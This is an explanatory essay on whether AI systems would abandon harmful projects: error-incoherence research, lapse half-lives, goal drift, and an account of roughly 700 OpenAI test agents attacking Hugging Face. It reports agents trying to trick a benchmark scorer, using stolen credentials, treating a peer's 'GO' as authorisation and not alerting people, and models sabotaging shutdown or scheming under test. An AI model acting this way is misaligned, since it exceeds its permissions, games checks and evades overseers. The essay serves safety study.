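This persona would be good at recognising a harmful project, but it could not stop one. Dietz and colleagues trained it to report, decided when it would speak, and removed its reviews from the conversation so they could not influence the main persona. To use it as a restraint, a developer would have to run it before each action and let it refuse.

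## Random variation from one run to the next

Language models pick their tokens partly by chance, so a model might stop pursuing a harmful project in some runs even if no drive or persona opposed it. The best-known research on this kind of variation began with a hypothesis about intelligence in general.

### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein hypothesized that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently. He based this partly on people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet have conflicting, shifting goals and often sabotage themselves. He also based it on language models, whose unexpected behavior was ill-conceived and could change with a slightly different prompt or random seed. They almost never seemed to be pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions.

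He had no objective measure of intelligence or coherence, so he relied on the judgment of 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He didn't tell them the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it.

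Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and gave several reasons for doubt. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken complicated behaviour for incoherent behaviour. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people can't explain. Part of the problem was the question, which asked both how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermined itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that the two answers can differ. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but an entity can pursue many complicated goals without working against itself.

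Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be easier to notice than a coherent wrong goal. A highly coherent AI with slightly wrong values might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests, whereas an incoherent one would misbehave visibly throughout its development. In a footnote, he restated the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, statistical quantities that researchers can measure without relying on anyone's opinion.

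### How error-incoherence works

Hägele and colleagues, a group that included Sohl-Dickstein, made such measurements for their 2026 paper. They had a model attempt the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = squared bias + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0% if the model always makes the same mistakes and 100% if its mistakes have no consistent part.

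Suppose a model writes the same program many times, and ten automatic tests check each version. A version scores 0 on a test it passes and 1 on a test it fails. If half the versions fail a test, their average score on it is 0.5. The correct score is 0, so the squared bias is 0.25. Each version's score is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is also 0.25. If every version fails a test, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0.

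Two models take the same ten tests. The weaker one always fails two, fails another four half the time, and always passes the other four. The stronger one fails each test one time in ten. The table gives their averages over all ten tests.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

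The stronger model makes a quarter as many errors, and its results vary slightly less. But its error-incoherence is much higher because it has almost no consistent mistakes left. High error-incoherence therefore describes the errors that remain, not how erratic the model is overall.

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all recent models at the time. The tasks included benchmarks of difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and repairs to real software (SWE-bench). The researchers also asked the models about matters such as being disconnected or having their goals changed.

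The models attempted each question at least 30 times. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers also varied the example questions at the start of the prompt, so some of the measured variation comes from those changes rather than chance. An AI that returned to a project with the same notes each time might vary less.

### Longer tasks and larger models

In every model and task that Hägele and colleagues measured, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or, in the software repairs, with the number of actions. They call this their most robust finding.

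Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. A larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to go back and correct mistakes.

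*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts may vary more, whoever makes them, because a long argument can support several answers to a question, while a short one may make only one look plausible. The experiment can't rule this out. If this explanation is correct, a long project with only one sensible way forward might show no such variation.

Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models did better on questions of every difficulty. As size increased, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3.

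The researchers also built an artificial task to test whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They wrote a simple procedure, called an optimiser, that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface by taking many small steps downhill. They then trained small networks similar to language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate it. Each network received its current position and predicted the next step. For the test, each network started from thousands of different points and took 2,048 steps from each, relying on its own predictions.

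Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that their average finishing point got close to the target sooner than their individual finishing points did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to keep to it over a long series of actions. But these networks always chose the most likely token, so the variation came from their starting points rather than from chance. In addition, the smaller networks missed the target because they lacked skill, not because they had learned to aim at something else.

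Combining several answers makes a model more consistent. When the researchers averaged E of o4-mini's answers to the science questions, the variance fell to about 1/E of its original size and the bias did not change. Averaging nine attempts by the stronger model in the table would reduce its variance from 0.09 to 0.01, its total error from 0.10 to 0.02, and its error-incoherence from 90% to 50%.

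Hägele and colleagues note that an AI acting in the world usually can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo one before making the next. But it could deliberate several times before it acts. Suppose an AI decides to continue a harmful project in 70% of separate deliberations. If it followed the majority of nine independent deliberations, it would continue about 90% of the time, losing most of its accidental restraint. The same vote would remove most of the accidental harm from an AI that decides to continue in only 30% of deliberations, since it would then continue about 10% of the time.

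Hägele and colleagues note that part of a model's bias may come from failing to learn its training goal, and part from a difference between that goal and what the developers wanted. Better models should reduce the first part along with the variance, but the second would remain because these models would pursue the flawed goal more exactly. Suppose the stronger model's squared bias of 0.01 came entirely from a flawed goal, and further progress cut its variance from 0.09 to 0.001. Its error-incoherence would then fall from 90% to about 9%. The researchers believe their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, but they worry that such flaws would come to dominate the errors of very capable models with badly specified goals.

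### The dispute over the paper

The wording of the original paper invited a much broader reading than its experiments supported. Hägele and colleagues wrote in the first abstract that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In February 2026 the LessWrong writer RobertM criticised the paper, and the blog post that announced it, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM objected to the word "incoherence" and argued that the results on model size tended to go against that broader reading, since coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. As Gemma 3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

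One of the paper's authors replied that the overall result depends on how much weight each experiment gets. The author concluded only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent.

They disagreed more deeply about what a high figure would mean for safety. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which gives an error-incoherence of at least 99.9%, and asked why this should reassure anyone. The author thought this would be a much better position, because any unwanted goal would probably differ between instances and change over time.

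RobertM's example is most troubling if the AI is a deceptive schemer, which behaves well in tests so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. The author answered that a schemer's failures would count as bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true when the schemer acts on its goal during the test. But if it behaves well throughout, the hidden goal adds nothing to the measured bias, and the only errors measured are its ordinary slips. It could then have very high error-incoherence and still carry out a single plan once it saw an opportunity.

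The two sides also disagreed about how hard it is to build a coherent AI. Hägele and colleagues argue that systems that consistently pursue one fixed goal are a tiny share of all possible complex systems, so building one should take considerable effort. RobertM replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training reliably produces those. The author agreed with the comparison. Developers have to work for almost every useful property, and the open question is whether a model will become good at pursuing goals before or after it acquires the right ones.

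David Johnston defended the paper's relevance in the comments on RobertM's post. A common worry is that an advanced AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its values do, leaving it competent but pursuing the wrong goal. Johnston pointed out that such an AI would usually fail in a consistent way, because a competent agent seldom gains anything by choosing at random. For example, one game-playing agent learned to go right when its designers wanted it to fetch a coin. An agent that drew a new goal at random each day would accomplish little, however able it was. If capable models fail inconsistently, that is some evidence against the worry.

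Johnston thought it fair to call this extremely weak evidence. If he is right, capable AIs are less likely to acquire a steady wrong goal, but his argument gives no reason to expect that an AI which already had one would give it up.

The writer Gwern replied that acting at random is often the best strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, a player with any regular habit loses to an opponent who spots it, so the best players choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability. Their choices would count as noise under error-incoherence, however well they played. *Why Be Random?*, a philosophy paper, adds that engineers often improve programs by adding randomness. The Go program AlphaZero, for instance, chooses which moves to explore partly at random.

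An AI hiding a harmful project from inspectors would have a similar reason to vary when and how it worked. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome, meaning whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing at a task, from consistency in the actions it takes along the way. An AI that broke into a network by a different route each time and always stole the passwords would be hard to predict but show no restraint.

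The authors accepted part of the criticism. One wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They hadn't studied how few errors models make, or whether the errors within a single transcript tend to agree. The blog post now refers throughout to incoherence in errors, and the revised abstract says that longer reasoning makes models' "failures" more incoherent, where the original said this of the models themselves. But the abstract still predicts that future AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

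### What the same data show about consistency

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-analysed the original paper's raw data and found that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence is approximately the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers.

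Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The small model is always right on four questions, always wrong on four, and right six times out of ten on each of the other two. Of its 48 wrong answers, 8 are departures from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 17%. The large model is always right on nine questions and right six times out of ten on the last. All 4 of its wrong answers are departures from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 100%. The large model's error-incoherence is six times as high as the small model's, even though it departs from its usual answer half as often.

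Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The same was true on the science questions. Larger models were therefore more consistent even where their error-incoherence was higher.

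This is strong evidence against the idea that models become more erratic as they grow, but weaker evidence against the finding about long reasoning. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, which would normally reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose.

A model can also vary its answers without being incoherent, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the options. In one well-known experiment, researchers gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Graham and colleagues cite later work in which the resistance largely disappeared once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority. The models had probably interpreted an unclear instruction differently from run to run. *On the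 Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise lists unclear tasks, along with chance and changes in the agent's behaviour, among the reasons an agent succeeds in one run and fails in the next. An AI that appears to hold back in one run may therefore have understood its instructions differently that time.

To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that had high stakes or a clear answer, such as what a model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each question 20 times. Another model then grouped the answers, separating any that a single agent could not sincerely hold at once. On average, the models held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means that they never contradicted themselves. If their actions were as steady as these answers, chance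 would seldom stop or start a harmful project.

Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code to produce emergent misalignment held the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible accounts. When asked about unintended goals, it admitted to seeking power in one answer and gave noble reasons for breaking rules in another.

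The contradictions may come largely from the crude way researchers produce these models, so they may not show that misaligned AIs are usually divided. The training also damaged the model, whose score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 78%. That damage can't be the whole explanation, because other models in the study contradicted themselves without losing any such ability. But mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in two models that the researchers had trained to give politically slanted answers about economics. An AI that became misaligned gradually, during its normal training, could be far more consistent.

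### Whether chance would end a project

Error-incoherence can still be informative about restraint if testers treat refraining from harm as correct and count every harmful act as an error. Suppose testers place two AIs in ten kinds of situation, and each AI does harm in a tenth of its runs overall. The first does harm in 10% of its runs in every kind of situation, so its squared bias is 0.01, its variance is 0.09, and its error-incoherence is 90%. The second always does harm in one kind of situation and never in the other nine, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The overall rate of harm wouldn't distinguish the two AIs, but the second would never abandon a project that kept it in the one kind of situation where it does harm.

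How much the erratic AI's lapses would help depends on the project. Suppose the project takes ten steps, with at most one step in each run. If a single missed run ruined the project, the AI would have one chance in ten billion of taking all ten steps in a row. If progress carried over between runs, the lapses would only delay the project, as in the server example when one run in ten was hostile. An AI that drops the project by chance doesn't object to it, so it has no reason to undo earlier work or warn anyone. Random lapses can also interrupt useful work. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

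If an AI can try again, variation may even help it succeed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent, built on one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, that attempted 87 tasks repeatedly. A single attempt succeeded 19.3% of the time on average. The agent passed 24 tasks (27.6%) at least once, but only 12 every time. For a harmful task that only has to succeed once, the relevant measure is the share of tasks passed at least once.

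Variation between runs also gives little indication of what a model will do later in a run, once it has taken up a project. In the security tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond its limits in only about 45% of the replays that began just before it committed to its plan. Counting each of those as an error gives an error-incoherence of 55%, so by this measure the failure was more random than consistent. Yet in the original run, the model kept to the plan after committing to it.

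A more direct test of restraint would start an AI partway through the same harmful project many times and record how often it abandons the project. The test would then have to let the AI find the abandoned work in later runs, to see whether it resumes the project.

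## How long an AI keeps to one project

An AI could stop working on a harmful project because of a conflicting drive, a change of persona, or chance. Any such stop is a lapse. How much lapses protect against harm depends on how often they happen, how long the project takes, and whether anything restarts it.

### The half-life calculation

The simplest assumption is that an AI is equally likely to lapse in every hour of work. It then has a half-life, like a radioactive element, which is the length of work over which it has an even chance of lapsing. If the half-life is *h* and the project takes *T* hours, the chance of finishing without a lapse is

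2^(−*T*/*h*)

Suppose a project takes 160 hours, or four working weeks. For an AI with a half-life of 16 hours, that is ten half-lives, so its chance of finishing without lapsing is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. An AI with a half-life of 160 hours has a 50% chance. The first AI has a 4.2% chance of lapsing each hour and the second 0.4%, so cutting the hourly risk to a tenth makes success about 500 times as likely. A 90% chance would require a half-life of about 1,050 hours.

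The formula comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* by the Oxford philosopher Ord (2025), who applied it to failure at a task rather than to lapses. He used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on how AI agents performed on 170 tasks, mainly in software. The agents succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer. Ord's curve fitted this decline about as well as METR's own, though better for some models than for others, and it had one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks 32% as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%.

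The formula fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, their success rate at 12 hours would be 6%, but it was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. Ord noted that the pattern could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the risk of failure is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(*T*/*h*)^*k*). When *k* is 1, this is the original formula, and when *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table gives the chance of success for a half-life (*h*) of 16 hours.

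| | 1.6 hours | 16 hours | 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (*k* = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| People (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

If lapses followed the middle row, the original formula would understate the chance of finishing the 160-hour project more than sixtyfold.

However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that we can't tell from such a curve whether the risk falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with constant risk on each task. Its overall success rate drops by 27% between very short tasks and one-hour tasks, but by less than 5% between eight-hour and nine-hour tasks. The risk appears to fall only because nearly all the agent's successes at those longer lengths are on the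 easier half.

Running each task several times helps show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If the risk is constant, the agent should succeed in both of two runs of a ten-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run of a 20-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the risk falls during a run, two successes should be rarer than that, because both runs have to get through the riskier early hours. Zhao found no evidence of falling risk in METR's data. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the risk seemed to rise.

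That result depends on assumptions the data can't confirm, for example that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones. In the newer release, the result also depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take.

If the risk of lapsing falls as a project goes on, an AI that gets through the first weeks of a harmful project will probably finish it, as the momentum effect in Claude Mythos 5 would suggest. If the risk rises, the AI is more likely to stop near the end, when it may already have done much of the damage.

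### Restarting from notes

So far the AI has had to finish in one unbroken attempt. Suppose instead it divides the 160-hour project into ten 16-hour stages and saves notes after each. With a half-life of 16 hours, it has a 50% chance of finishing each stage without lapsing. If it lapses, a new run reads the notes and restarts that stage. Each stage then takes two attempts on average, so the project takes about 20. No attempt lasts longer than 16 hours, so the average total can't exceed 320 hours.

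The true average is lower because many attempts lapse early. The table compares three ways of working. All three have the same constant risk of lapsing, and a new attempt starts immediately after every lapse.

| When the AI saves its progress | Average work needed to finish |
|---|---|
| Never | About 23,600 hours |
| Every 16 hours | About 230 hours |
| Every hour | About 164 hours |

An AI that keeps hourly notes loses only about 2% of its time to lapses, even if it has almost no chance of finishing the project in one attempt. Agents can already continue others' work, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

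Some projects are harder to divide this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, since many people could work on them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The notes have to explain what was tried and learned, and a new run needs time to absorb them. If each of the 20 attempts began with four hours of reading, the project would take up to 80 more hours, but starting over after every lapse would take far longer.

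The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. METR's results suggest that attempts at the same task often aren't. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Lapses might also recur from one attempt to the next. If one of the AI's drives makes it stop whenever it reaches stage seven, a hundred attempts will all end there, but if the AI merely gets distracted half the time, a few more attempts will get it through.

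A lapse can also end the project for good, for example if the run leaves a warning that later runs obey, or destroys the earlier work. Let *r* be the share of lapses that do this. Each attempt at a stage succeeds half the time, and after a lapse the AI gets another attempt with probability 1 − *r*. The chance of eventually getting through the stage is therefore 1/(1 + *r*), and the chance of getting through all ten is 1/(1 + *r*)¹⁰.

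| Share of lapses that end the project | Chance that the project is ever finished |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 2% |
| All | 0.1% |

The AI lapses equally often per hour of work in every row, but the lasting effects of a lapse differ. A modest number of deliberate, lasting refusals would therefore restrain an AI more than a large number of distractions.

### What time horizons measure

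METR measures whether AI agents fail at tasks, which is different from whether they abandon them. An agent can keep trying until it runs out of time and still fail, or abandon a task it could easily have finished. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It isn't how long the model can work alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

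Time horizons still put an upper bound on how often models lapse. An agent that finishes a task must have kept to it, or at least come back to it. If a model succeeds at half of all 40-hour tasks in single runs, it can't be permanently abandoning much more than half of them. Its half-life for lapses is at least about as long as its time horizon, and probably longer, since many of its failures are mistakes rather than lapses. But developers' training encourages models to complete these tasks. A model might much sooner abandon a project that some of its drives oppose.

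METR (2026) found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra gave figures of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later (Cotra, 2026). METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

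If a working week is 40 hours and the half-life for lapses is at least that long, the constant-risk formula gives at least a 6% chance of finishing the 160-hour project in one attempt. Two more doublings of the half-life, which would take about seven months at the current rate, would raise that chance to at least 50%.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed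 in several ways for errors in how long people were recorded or estimated to take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

AI time horizons are much shorter on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's older tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, whereas real work is messier.

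Models are also weaker where judgement matters. For its update, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A campaign to control a society would require a lot of judgement, so an AI might well fail at it. That would protect people for a time, but it would not be restraint, because the AI would still be trying to take control.

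Developers have strong commercial reasons to make models keep going. Much valuable work takes people days or weeks, and an agent that drops it halfway wastes computing time and leaves somebody else to finish. Even modest unreliability compounds over a long task. Ord points out that an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

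The main training method for such work is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. It works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. If only finished tasks are rewarded, the model gets nothing for an attempt it abandons, whether it got distracted or had moral objections. This training should therefore make models abandon tasks less often, whatever the reason, unless developers also reward stopping for good reasons, as Anthropic did when it trained one version of Mythos 5 to accept failure.

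Researchers could measure lapsing directly by following many runs and recording when each one stops. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for episodes of up to 20 steps, which an agent can end early by making a "claim". It estimates the chance that an agent ends the episode at each step, given that it hasn't already, and the average number of steps agents go without making a claim. Researchers could measure a half-life for harmful projects in the same way. They can't calculate one from error-incoherence, which doesn't record when a run stops.

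### Agents that lose their goal

Some agents have abandoned a project. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Backlund and Petersson, models ran a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a fee of $2 a day. A run could take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that an order had arrived, could not restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.

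The breakdowns weren't clearly connected to when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, which suggests that they didn't come from a lack of memory. Claude closed the business because it had misread its situation, not because it objected to selling snacks, and a new run with accurate notes could have reopened the machine the next day. These were models from early 2025, and the best current models could hardly have a week-long time horizon if they broke down as often.

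A model can also keep working while its goal changes. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The model bought and sold shares at each step, which represented three months. News articles and emails from investors and staff pressed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

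The drift score measures how much less of its budget a model invested in line with its goal than it did when nobody pressed it. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to make a profit. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift in every model.

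In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit as a means of cutting emissions later, then switch to cutting emissions when the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always switched correctly, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs it never misdirected new investments, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old shares. In the hardest setting, it kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

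Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, the models mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions explains little. When they filled the phase with examples of the model answering in random strings, drift increased with the number of examples. They think models tend to repeat the behaviour in their own record, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

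This kind of drift is unlikely to restrain an AI. The models that failed the harder version kept making money after the reason for making it had gone. An AI that gathered money or power as a step towards some other goal might likewise keep gathering them after it had drifted from that goal.

Newer models drift less from their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were told to maximise profit while being pressed to cut emissions. All the newer models kept pursuing profit for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again.

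They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure when they started afresh, adopted the drift and usually made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting generally recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently did. When the record came from a 32-step version of the switching task, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to the goal within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

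A model's record of its own past actions can also keep it pursuing an old goal. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues rewrote its original instructions to say that the goal was cutting emissions. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept seeking profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

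How well a model followed instructions did not explain whether it resisted inheriting drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its original instructions when a user's message contradicted them, but it readily inherited drift. Results from a simulated emergency room, where the models had to rank patients, suggest that the effect of an inherited record also depends heavily on the setting.

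Inherited drift could raise the share of lapses that end a harmful project. If one run drifts away from the project and the next reads its full record, the next may drift away too. Inherited drift could also lead a run to take up a harmful project it would never have begun on its own. Both effects depend heavily on what one run passes to the next. The models in this experiment received the full record of the earlier run, including its mistakes. An AI that restarted from notes saved before the lapse would pass on the goal and the finished work but no record of the lapse.

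## When many copies of one model act together

When a harmful project uses hundreds of instances of a model at once, each has a chance to object, so the group will probably contain a few objectors even if objections are rare. Their ability to restrain the group depends on whether they can do more than refuse to take part themselves. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join it or objected to parts of it.

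### How the attack began

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw gives no way in.

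The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. On 8 July, agents that were stuck found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They quickly learned how to work out the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the automated scorer would check how they got it. So they spent much of their effort trying to trick the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and the next day hundreds of agents joined a break-in, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

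The scorer that OpenAI actually used made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A group like this probably contains fewer objectors than most. Sharing the same weights may also have helped the agents cooperate. METR often saw them understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the writer and the reader were the same model working on similar tasks.

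### How many agents objected

When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. The rest, at most 53, did not necessarily object, since a few agents on the board kept to their own tasks.

METR searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and found that agents often wrote this in their reasoning. Some asked themselves whether the attack was ethical. METR did not count how many agents had doubts, but it found that doubts very rarely limited what an agent did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

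METR describes one agent that refused completely. It realised that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and decided to keep away. METR doesn't say what the agent did afterwards. The attack continued without it, since it was only one of about 700. Another agent found a key that would have let it delete or reboot Hugging Face's servers. It left the servers alone because of the ethical risk, but went on using stolen credentials.

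There may have been more refusals than this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some agents "walked away", without giving a total, and quotes the reasoning of two, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". It also says that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. That would be the closest any instance came in the incident to undoing another's work. But in the message quoted as an example, an agent only announces that it is declining to take part, and OpenAI does not say whether any transfer was stopped.

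A third agent in OpenAI's account stopped because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had the right to approve the attack. An objection based on a lack of permission is weak when any other copy can appear to give permission.

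METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for any agent that tried to warn people. Between three and six agents considered it, and none did. Some decided reporting the problem was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and didn't look for one. Some treated the board as the proper authority, including an agent that found a private key in some logs and called on the other agents to contain the leak.

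Most agents joined with little persuasion. METR had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. These labels overlap, and METR had no time to check them in detail. Still, they suggest that most of the agents made the same decision because they were nearly identical and faced the same problem. If so, more copies would have added few independent opinions.

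### What the agents could veto

The agents had rules for stopping one another. An agent could send a message marked HOLD to ask others to wait or to leave something alone, or one marked VETO to reject a proposal. A piece of shared work could also have an owner, whom the others expected to make any changes. These conventions were mostly meant to keep agents from interfering with one another.

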